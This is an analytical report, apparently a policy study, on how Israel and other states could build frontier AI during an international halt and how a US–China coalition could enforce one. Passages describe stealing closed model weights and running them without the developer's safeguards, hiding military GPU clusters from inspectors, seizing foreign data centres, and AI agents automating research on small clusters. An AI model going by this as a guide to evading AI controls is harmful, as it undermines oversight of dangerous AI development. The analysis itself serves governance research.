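The army finds much of Israel's technical talent early. It drafts most Jewish Israelis at 18 and sends some of the best at mathematics and computing to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, or to Talpiot, a programme that puts about 50 recruits a year through a science degree before they do military research. Many later start companies or join foreign ones while remaining in the reserves. The government could staff part of a secret AI project with call-up orders, which India and Japan could not do because they have no conscription.

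The war that began in October 2023 drove some specialists away. About 8,300 technology workers, around 2% of the industry's workforce, left Israel for a year or more between that month and July 2024, according to the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. The agency did not count AI researchers separately. The government wants to bring 100 scientists home, but only three had agreed by August 2026, according to *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, an analysis in the Israeli business daily Globes.

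### Chips that Israelis design and Taiwan makes

Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox for about $7 billion in 2020. Mellanox's InfiniBand equipment links thousands of GPUs so they can train one model together. Nvidia plans a large campus near Tivon in the north and now employs more than 6,000 people in Israel, according to *Nvidia Announces AI Infrastructure Expansion in Israel With Over 200,000 GPUs*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. Michael Kagan, a Mellanox founder who is now Nvidia's chief technology officer, said in November 2026 that Israeli teams had designed or helped design all of Nvidia's chips, according to Wrobel's *Israel must build own AI infrastructure or risk dependence on foreign tech*. Amazon's Trainium chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up that Amazon bought in 2015. Intel's Gaudi chips, which some Indian bidders offered in their government's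 tenders, began at another Israeli start-up, Habana Labs.

Kagan also called Israel one of the three countries at the frontier of AI, after the United States and China. That is fair for its chip engineers, but no Israeli general-purpose model ranks that high.

The most advanced of these chips are made in Taiwan. Intel has a large plant at Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, whose process is roughly comparable with the 7-nanometre technology that SMIC uses in China. If a government seized the plant during a halt, it would soon need American parts and service. Israel also has no manufacturer of high-bandwidth memory. The national plan includes attracting a factory for chips of 5 nanometres or below, but in 2024 Intel stopped work on a multibillion-dollar expansion at Kiryat Gat.

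A halt would still cost Israel a lot. MIRI's draft restricts research on better AI chips, the work that many Nvidia and Amazon engineers in Israel do. Technology products and services make up more than half of the country's exports.

American rules have treated Israel as a slightly less trusted ally than Japan or South Korea. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited Israel to about 50,000 H100s through 2027 but set no such limit for the other two. The November 2026 rule restricts Israel's chip designers more than its chip buyers, so Israel can still buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and has begun to.

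### From thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands

Israel's known AI supercomputers are small. Nvidia built one of them, Israel-1, in 2023 for its own work and its customers' tests. The state subsidised another, a national system that start-ups and researchers can rent. Its operator is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that was the parent of Russia's Yandex until 2024. CoinGape reports that a shortage of computing power has pushed some Israeli start-ups to move part of their operations abroad.

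On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030, for training and running models. SDS AI, a company in Modiin, plans to add 30,240 Rubin GPUs in 2027 and have 100,000 GPUs by 2029, according to Wrobel's *Nvidia and partners to deploy over 200,000 AI chips at data centers*. Nebius and the American company Crusoe each plan to install "tens of thousands", and the fourth, Highrise AI, has not given a number.

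The table uses the same assumptions as before, with a Rubin chip equal to eight H100s. The last row assumes that half of the 200,000 chips are Rubins and half are B200s.

| Chips | Who controls them | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel-1 (2,048 H100s) | Nvidia | 2,050 | 14 days | 19 years |
| National supercomputer (about 4,000 B200s) | Nebius | 9,200 | 3 days | 4.3 years |
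| First 5,000 GPUs of the national plan, if B200s | Israeli government or its contractor | 11,500 | 2.5 days | 3.4 years |
| SDS AI's 2027 order | SDS AI | 242,000 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| All 200,000 by 2030 | Four companies | 1 million | 40 minutes | 2 weeks |

SDS AI's order would give one Israeli company about five times as many H100-equivalents as South Korea's government said it had "secured" in November 2026. SDS AI runs four sites and may divide the chips among them. If it put them all in one place, the cluster could repeat the largest training run of mid-2025 faster than any other machine of published size now planned for 2027 in the five states.

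The programme's reported cost casts some doubt on the later phases. Wrobel reports that the four companies have bought the chips and that the whole programme will cost an estimated several billion dollars. But 200,000 chips would cost $6.2 billion even at the 2025 price of an H100, and Rubins are far more expensive. At the price South Korea has budgeted, which probably includes buildings and power, SDS AI's 2027 order alone would cost nearly $9 billion. The companies have probably paid for only part of what they announced.

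Electricity is another constraint. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate, says Israel needs about 2 GW for AI, data centres and chip factories. Wrobel puts current capacity at 1.5 GW, which must include a lot besides AI hardware, since it would be enough for about a million H100s. At 2 kW each, 200,000 B200s would need 400 MW, and Rubins would need more. Israel's grid has no working connection to its neighbours and runs mostly on gas from a few offshore fields. The government shut two of them during the June 2025 war with Iran.

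The same war showed how exposed Israeli research sites are. An Iranian missile destroyed laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, one of the country's main scientific centres. Israel has much better air defences than Russia, but it is small and entirely within Iran's range. Iranian drones have already disabled Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Some operators build underground, which protects the chips but makes construction and cooling more expensive. Oracle's data centre in Jerusalem is several storeys below the surface.

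The national plan also orders a study of AI computing in low Earth orbit. Inspectors could not visit chips there, but other states can see every launch, and a satellite large enough to power thousands of GPUs would be hard to miss.

### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs, founded in Tel Aviv in 2017, is the best evidence that Israelis can train large general models in Israel. Its Jurassic-1, released in August 2021, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3 from a year earlier. AI21 trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took around 3×10^23 FLOP, a third of MIRI's Strict Threshold. Few companies had then done a training run that large.

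AI21's later Jamba models need less computation than a transformer to process long texts. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, while Jamba replaces most of those comparisons with layers that carry forward a compressed summary of the text. The largest version, from August 2024, has 398 billion parameters and uses 94 billion of them for each token. Its training run probably exceeded the Strict Threshold, since that would have required only 1.8 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Soket used for EKA-1.

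AI21 then fell behind. In December 2025 the Israeli press reported that Nvidia was negotiating to buy it for $2 billion to $3 billion, mainly for its roughly 200 employees. That is $10 million to $15 million per employee, a sign of how scarce people with this experience are. In August 2026 Globes described other Israeli AI companies as being sold or failing. Foreign buyers usually keep the engineers in Israel, but the engineers' chips, budgets and research priorities then come from abroad.

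### Would an office in Tel Aviv be enough?

Ilya Sutskever grew up partly in Jerusalem and studied at Israel's Open University before he moved to Canada. He founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. SSI's website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Sutskever wants to keep safety ahead of capability, but MIRI's draft would still stop SSI.

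SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia invested another $5 billion, the Israeli paper Calcalist reported, citing Reuters. The three rounds total $8 billion, the figure Singh takes from The Economist, although Globes gives $7 billion. Both totals exceed what Japan has offered Noetra.

SSI used Google's AI chips, through Google's cloud, until its deal with Nvidia gave it access to Rubin chips, according to the Brazilian report *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026). SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, but has not said how much it has now. If it spent all of Nvidia's $5 billion on Rubins at the price South Korea has budgeted, it would get about 17,000, equivalent to 138,000 H100s. With those, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in three and a half months.

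Very little is public about what SSI does with its chips. Sutskever says the field has moved from an "age of scaling", when more data and chips were enough, to one that needs new ideas. He says the company's research focuses on neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. In August 2026, SSI investor Gavin Baker said a first model would appear within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. No public release seems to have followed.

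Unnamed experts told Globes that SSI may have found a way for a model to update its parameters as it reads, whereas today's models stop learning when training ends. This is speculation, and Uri Eliabayev, an Israeli consultant, doubted it would matter as much as its supporters claim. If the experts are right, MIRI's limit on further training would be harder to apply, because the model would do some training every time anyone used it. Globes adds that such models might be more efficient and reduce the advantage of size, which would favour a small country.

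Most of SSI is in America. It had more than 50 employees by August 2026, and Globes reports that only a few of them are in Israel. One early recruit there was Yair Carmon, a machine-learning researcher at Tel Aviv University, according to Calcalist. SSI has not disclosed where its chips are, but nothing suggests they are in Israel, which in 2026 had no known cluster large enough for a company with billions of dollars to spend.

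SSI's office in Israel gives a few residents knowledge of an unusual research programme, but it does not make it possible to build a superintelligence there today. SSI could send more staff if it wanted to leave the United States, though they would still need chips. The 2027 data centres could supply them, and SDS AI's chief executive, Danny Bilitski, is already inviting foreign AI companies to train their next models in Israel. The government's plan also includes attracting leading AI labs.

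### What the government pays for

The government wants to lead the world in using AI. The National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (August 2026) says the country's advantage will come "not from building the largest AI models" but from bringing AI into daily life faster than anyone else. A new institute will run 10 to 14 projects a year on problems such as fourth-grade mathematics, traffic on a main motorway and a patient's first meeting with a doctor, according to JNS's *Israel’s national infrastructure will run on AI within a few years* (2026).

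A committee led by Jacob Nagel, a former national security adviser, had earlier proposed a much larger plan. Its 2025 proposal was to spend 25 billion shekels over five years (a shekel is worth roughly a third of a dollar), including 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips within two years. If those chips were B200s, the Israeli state would have owned the equivalent of 138,000 H100s, a machine as large as the frontier clusters of 2025.

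The August plan replaced this with a project led by private companies to install at least 100,000 accelerators, starting with 5,000. It contains no itemised budget. Globes puts the cost of the first 5,000 at about 1 billion shekels, on top of 1.1 billion already approved, and describes a dispute over whether to put the state's supercomputer abroad. It would be safer from missiles there, but the government could not use it if it defied a halt.

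Askal sounded more ambitious in November. He called for a national model, a domestic supply of computing power and 300,000 GPUs, a third of them for universities, public services, the army and start-ups. He put the cost at $2 billion to $5 billion a year, and the government has committed none of it. He wanted Israel to depend less on other countries. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily restricted access to its strongest models to comply with a US Commerce Department order, and Askal warned that Israel could not count on the United States or China for permanent access.

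Israel spends far more on defence, at least 110 billion shekels in 2026. The army doesn't publish its AI spending, but it has used AI heavily in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army called it a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence and said people chose the targets. In 2025 +972 and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, with a dataset of about 100 billion words, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a frontier model.

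These are narrow systems or small models, so a halt would not affect most of them. They also depend on American companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the army was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. That gives the army its own reason to want computers in Israel, but intelligence work does not require a frontier model.

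### Civilian declarations and military exceptions

Israel does not appear to have taken an official position on limiting frontier AI. The August plan proposes a National Ethics Council, but one that would address transparency, fairness and privacy in public services. The plan also calls for AI security laboratories and a role for Israel in setting international standards. Askal spoke in November about trustworthy and secure systems, but the reports of his speech mention no limit on what anyone may build.

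Israel has been much more willing to join general agreements on AI than to accept limits on its military use. It joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries recognised the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, and the ministerial statement at Seoul the next year. In September 2024 it was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that lets members exempt activities that protect national security. But when more than 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a call for responsible use of military AI at a 2023 conference in The Hague, Israel attended and did not sign. It also abstained that year when the UN General Assembly voted to study autonomous weapons.

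MIRI's proposed ban would fit this record because it allows narrow military systems. Inspections would be the main difficulty, since Israel would have to declare even the army's clusters and admit American and Chinese inspectors to suspect sites. Israel has never acknowledged its nuclear weapons, and its officials would probably insist on keeping intelligence facilities closed to inspectors.

Washington would have plenty of influence over the decision. It gives Israel $3.8 billion a year in military aid under an agreement that runs until 2028, and nearly every AI chip in the country is American. Israel would therefore be more likely to sign and keep some military computing secret than to refuse openly. A few thousand GPUs in an underground military site might escape notice, but SDS AI's planned cluster would be much harder to hide, and its supplier would know how many chips it had delivered.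 Israeli officials would want the same checks in Iran, but no American supplier could report how many chips Iran has.

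## How a state behind the frontier could catch up during a halt

None of the five states could have matched the leading models of 2026 with its own chips and methods. A halt would make catching up easier in one respect, because the leaders would stop advancing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about five times a year, so today a follower has to expand that fast just to stay equally far behind. During a halt, a state could narrow the gap by using other people's models, improving its own methods, finding more chips or attracting people who know how to use them.

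### Downloading a head start

The cheapest way to begin is to download an open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A state with no AI developers of its own would therefore be perhaps four to eight months behind the leaders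 when a halt began, provided it had kept copies of the open-weight models.

Downloadable foreign models are better than any the five states have built alone. South Korea's models, the strongest among the five, are one to two years behind the frontier. Russian developers already build on foreign models because their own are weaker. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that China's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's products successful.

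Training a downloaded model further takes much less compute than training a new one. A new model begins with random parameters and has to learn grammar, facts and programming from trillions of tokens. A downloaded model has already learned them, so its new owner only has to add what is missing, for example by distilling a stronger model into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into another model. If the receiving model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, one pass through that text takes about 8×10^20 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a report, and 16 H100s would finish in a day and a half.

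How well distillation works depends on the size of the model being trained. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 33.8%. Developers can also tune a distilled model to particular benchmarks, so even the better ones may do worse in ordinary use than on those benchmarks.

Distillation stops helping once the student model matches its teacher, and in a halt nobody would release a better teacher. To go further, a state would have to train its models by trial and error on many practical tasks, which takes many more chips than distillation and a lot of work to build the tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for several-fold less compute but probably not for ten-fold less. Yandex's three supercomputers had about a thousandth of Anthropic's compute, a far larger gap.

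### Stealing the closed models

A state that can't train its own frontier model would have reason to steal the best closed one, which is months ahead of the best open one. The stolen weights would be small. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Barnett also points out that training leaves copies of a model on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that all of them are gone.

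Companies would still have to guard their models during a halt. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack them and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Russia, Israel and probably others among the five have intelligence services at the upper end of that range. Open-weight models may also help an attacker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that one of them, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

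A thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards, train it further, or use it to teach smaller models without the limits companies place on their customers. Banerjee argues in his forum notes, *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, that attackers would not make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A government would want the model for its own army, spies and researchers, and serving them takes far fewer chips than running a public service.

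An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some room for intermediate results. Even 16 would stay within the draft's limit for undeclared chips. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, after which a few can run it.

Running a stolen model for millions of people takes more chips. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it served its two main models to all its users with an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 made for China, and about 2,200 at peak. The closed frontier models are probably larger, though their developers don't publish sizes. If a stolen model needed ten times as much computation for each answer, a service on DeepSeek's scale would take around 20,000 chips. South Korea's government had about that much capacity in use in November 2026. Russia did not, but it could still run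 such a model for a few thousand officials.

A state could catch up with the leaders overnight by stealing the last model trained before the halt, but theft alone would not put it ahead. The state would not get the training data, the software used to train the model or the engineers who could explain why earlier attempts failed. To build a successor, it would still need thousands of chips and better methods.

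### What better methods could make up for

According to MIRI's draft, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. This estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), whose data cover 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and finds a faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. It assumes that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures the gain from extra compute and b the quality of the methods. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama share the same methods, so the paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations, which gives an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297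 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k, and using the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the least compute used to reach each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average was 60. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A LessWrong commenter called the results an overestimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10 per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

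Suppose a state can do a training run of 10^24 FLOP and wants a model as good as one trained with 500 times as much compute, 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run. If the compute needed to train such a model falls by a factor of r each year, the state can close the gap in ln(500)/ln(r) years, so differences in r matter a great deal over a few years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
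|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.5 |

At the end of that time the state could make a model like Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The table can't be extended to superintelligence, because nobody knows how far off that is.

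Developers have already covered most of this distance. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and it scored 148 on the Capabilities Index. Grok 4 scored 147 six and a half months earlier with 86 times as much compute. No rate in the table is nearly that fast. Part of the explanation lies with Grok 4, which Epoch considers inefficient for its size and whose compute figure it labels speculative. Moonshot may also have trained on stronger models' answers, as Anthropic alleges. Still, a government can now download a model about as good as Grok 4, so the "time to a run like Grok 4's" in the earlier tables indicates how much compute a state has, but no longer how long it would wait for that level of ability.

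The more useful figure for a state that wanted to pass the leaders is how fast ability would rise on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 a year for the frontier when its compute was also growing. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.55 units. A holdout that kept improving its methods at the old rate would therefore make a step of that size in a little under two years without buying more chips.

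### Would methods improve without the leaders?

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from years when a few companies were spending enormous sums. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and reasoning models. Leading companies use most of their compute for experiments, because many ideas that look good in a small test fail in a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago group's review, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and check.

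Another reason to expect a slowdown is that some algorithmic improvements help more as training runs grow, and a state whose stock of chips was fixed would not get that growing return. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer and an LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. On this reading, most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023 came from the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, both of which helped more as companies built bigger models.

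The work of Gundlach and colleagues implies a gain of about 2.2 times a year at the 10^23 FLOP scale. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would take nearly eight years to close. They ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP, so this estimate is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before it wrote even though training compute grew little, and credits better data for much of the improvement. A state could prepare better data with existing models and skilled people, although the leading American companies spend billions on it. A shortage of chips can also force developers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to store less intermediate data while a model reads long texts, and a method of training models to reason that uses less compute.

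A state behind the frontier can also copy many known ideas before it needs new ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less compute. MIRI's draft would ban further research of this kind in member states, but it could not withdraw papers already published.

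A holdout would probably move quickly for the first year or two, while it applied what the leaders had already worked out, then much more slowly. MIRI's rates of 16 to 60 come from years when followers had leaders to copy, so they fit the beginning of a halt at best. After that, threefold a year looks generous for a state with a few thousand chips. South Korea, with tens of thousands, could test many more ideas.

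### Renting, smuggling and seizing chips

A state without enough chips could try to rent them. Under MIRI's draft agreement, companies in non-member states could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor those chips for banned training, and members could end the rentals. A state that wanted to rent chips for banned training would therefore need a data centre in another non-member country. That country could switch the chips off whenever its interests changed, as Malaysia could do to the Chinese companies that rent chips in Johor.

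A holdout would keep any chips it smuggled in. If it obtained 3% as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China through 2025, it would have about 20,000, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in two years. But the smugglers supplying China could draw on the millions of chips Nvidia was selling around the world. During a halt, members would track new chips, and the United States and China would both look for missing ones.

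Chips already missing from the records would be the easier source. Barnett warns that investigators who rely on sales and bank records may miss smuggled chips, and that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips before it starts. A hidden stockpile would lose value as its chips aged.

Chips in a seized data centre are already wired together, powered and cooled, unlike smuggled chips. India could take over Google's planned hub in Andhra Pradesh, and Japan or Israel could seize sites that American companies operate. The owners would lock their accounts, erase their software and stop sending engineers and spare parts. A government with good engineers could probably get much of the hardware working again, though maybe not quickly. It could seize data centres only once, and the seizure would be public because the owners would have no reason to keep quiet.

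The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the clearest places for a lagging state to rent or seize chips. They have money, cheap energy and small populations, so they are building far more computing power than their own citizens need and looking for foreign customers. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a company with close ties to the ruling family, is building it, and 1 GW is for a project with OpenAI and its partners. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to install several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years.

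In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200 for training, so either purchase would equal about 80,000 H100s. With that many, either company could reach the Strict Threshold in nine hours and repeat a run of Grok 4's size in six months. If the 5 GW campus were ever full, it could hold about 3.5 million H100s, more than the estimated current total for all countries outside the United States and China. The full campus is planned for many years from now, and data centres on this scale are often finished late.

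The Emirates could also train large models, not only rent out machines. In 2023 the state's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training used about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the Strict Threshold and more than Japan's best-documented models used a year later.

Still, the Gulf is a poor place from which to defy the United States. Both countries need American licences for advanced chips, and American companies will operate much of the hardware and supply its software. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment so that it could keep buying from the United States. Both governments also depend on American weapons, and their data centres are within range of Iranian drones. A Russian or Indian project in Abu Dhabi would last only while the Emirati government thought it was worth the risk of angering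 the United States.

### Taking in researchers and companies

A host that already had chips would gain most from experienced people. Epoch AI reports that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that can copy much of what the leaders do, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A researcher who has worked at a leading company knows which experiments failed and could help a host avoid repeating many of them. RAND finds this kind of knowledge harder to protect than a model's weights, because it is spread over many people and places.

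During a race, what an engineer learned at OpenAI may be out of date a year after they leave. If the leaders halted, that knowledge would stay useful, and a government could take its time recruiting engineers like this.

India and South Korea could recruit their own emigrants, and Israel could recruit engineers at home. The Gulf states would have to rely on pay, but they could offer a lot. New research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year in the United States. Even at several million dollars each, a hundred experienced recruits would cost less than a single large data centre.

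Many researchers would refuse to join a holdout's programme, some because they agree with the halt and others because they would not want to risk arrest or move their families to a country under sanctions. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly. He thinks it would be hard to hide leading researchers suddenly disappearing into a secret programme, because so few people can do the work. A state that openly refused the halt would not need to hide them, so the coalition would know who had left but might be unable to bring them back.

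Companies would find it harder to move than individuals. A firm can register in Abu Dhabi in days, but its chips, customers and investors would mostly remain in member states. An AI company that moved would bring only skilled people, some data and perhaps a copy of its model. That would help India considerably, because it has idle GPUs, but would do little for Russia.

### AI systems that do the research

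A state short of researchers might instead use AI systems to do the research, which would not take many chips. DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply that each chip can produce about 1,850 tokens a second, so a thousand chips could run some 37,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. If the model needed ten times as much computing power, they could run 3,700 agents, close to the 5,000 or so technical staff that Scher and colleagues count at the top AI companies. If the agents were as good as those people, a state with Russia's resources could have a world-class research staff within days of stealing the model.

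The staff would still need to run experiments, which would compete with the agents for the same thousand chips. One run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy all of them for a month. Whether this would matter depends on how much new ideas can improve AI without more computing power.

Economists and AI researchers study this question by estimating the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort ever spent on AI methods also doubles their efficiency, the returns are 1. Above 1, AI systems that do research would improve their successors faster and faster, and below 1 the process would fade out. Published estimates fall on both sides. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that if this acceleration is possible on existing hardware, limits on chips would not prevent very powerful AI from appearing quickly. A compute treaty would then fail to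 stop even a state with a modest cluster.

An Epoch AI author now thinks an explosion is less likely, because so much past progress came from scaling up, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year once AI systems can do AI research. With that gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 10^29 FLOP run at the old efficiency, or 200 runs the size of Grok 4's. The forecast is about AI research in general, and companies with a million chips would have a better chance than a state with a thousand. The probability should be lower for such a state, but I see no good reason to call it negligible.

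The capability of the models that exist when a halt begins may matter more than the number of chips a holdout owns. In April 2026 Epoch AI described AI's help with companies' own research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. By August, Barnett was warning that companies were racing to automate this research. If a halt began before they succeeded, a holdout would have useful AI assistants but would still depend on its own researchers and chips. If it began afterwards, anyone who downloaded or stole a model that could do the research could keep improving AI methods on a small cluster, and inspectors would have to monitor what every small cluster was running as well as what it was training.

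## How a United States–China coalition could bring in or stop a holdout

Once a government has copied a strong model, nobody can be sure of making it give up the copy. A coalition's influence therefore comes mostly from what the holdout still needs from abroad and what it fears. The measures that Scher and colleagues propose range from chips and supervised AI for members to military attack. Governments have used every kind of measure in that range against nuclear programmes, and India, Israel and South Korea each faced some of them.

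The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would work on the five states if China belonged to the coalition.

| Measure | Russia | India | South Korea | Japan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and AI | Some appeal | Strong appeal | Strong appeal | Strong appeal | Strong appeal |
| Chip embargo | Very effective | Effective within a few years | Effective, but Seoul could withhold memory | Effective, but Tokyo could withhold chemicals and tools | Very effective before the 2027 chips arrive |
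| Wider sanctions | Effective only if China applies them | Effective if they last | Very effective | Very effective | Very effective |
| Sabotage | Possible, with a risk of retaliation | Possible | Hardly necessary | Hardly necessary | Possible |
| Military strikes | Too dangerous | Dangerous, above all for China | Hardly conceivable | Hardly conceivable | Dangerous and politically remote |

### What members would get

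Under Article I of the draft, only members may own or run AI chips in quantities that might become dangerous without supervision. A country that joined could keep its data centres, buy more chips and continue offering existing AI services under inspection. Similarly, a country without nuclear weapons may have reactors if it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This might matter a great deal to Israel, though Scher and colleagues admit that unequal inspections could make the agreement look unfair.

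The offer is weaker on AI models. South Korea, Japan and India would probably all ask for assured access to the best ones, but under the draft's article on testing, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A South Korean government worried about losing American AI could therefore still have that worry after signing.

The coalition could oblige American and Chinese companies to serve every member. Members would be more secure if they could run copies of the best models in their own inspected data centres, because nobody could switch the models off, but a government that later left the agreement might keep the weights. A middle course could follow the IAEA, which since 2019 has kept about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose usual supply of reactor fuel fails. An AI version might be a set of data centres in several smaller member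 states that ran existing models for all members.

Money could also keep researchers from moving to a host country. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying all the technical staff of the top AI companies what a new research scientist earns there would cost about $1.75 billion a year, less than a hundredth of what Alphabet expects to invest in 2026. A good salary for permitted work would probably do more than a threat of arrest to persuade an Indian researcher in California not to move home.

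Russia is the least likely of the five to join in exchange for access to foreign AI models, because its government wants domestic ones. But it does want chips, and a coalition could supply enough to meet its whole 2030 target, under inspection, for less than half a billion dollars. Washington would have to be willing to lift its chip sanctions while the war in Ukraine continued or soon after it ended.

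### Embargoes, and what happened to India

Under the draft's embargo, members also need authorisation to sell a non-member any non-AI chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which covers the main processors in phones, laptops and servers. India assembles a large share of the world's iPhones from imported parts, so the Coalition Technical Body could cripple one of India's most successful export industries by withholding authorisation. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop a holdout from renting their chips or using their AI models over the internet.

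An embargo would not affect the GPUs India already has, which would stay useful for a few years. A coalition would need a faster measure in the meantime, and sanctions are the obvious choice.

India's conduct after its 1998 nuclear tests is the most direct evidence of how it responds to sanctions. India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested one device in 1974 and five more in May 1998. As American law required, the United States then stopped most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, and opposed World Bank loans for anything but basic needs. Japan, India's largest aid donor, froze new loans. The Security Council called on India to stop its weapons programme and sign the treaty. India did neither, and its economy grew by about 6% that year.

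The sanctions soon weakened. Russia and France refused to take part, and within weeks of the tests Russia signed a new agreement to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. The US Congress exempted farm exports in July 1998, to protect American farmers. President George W. Bush lifted most of what remained in September 2001, when he wanted Indian and Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

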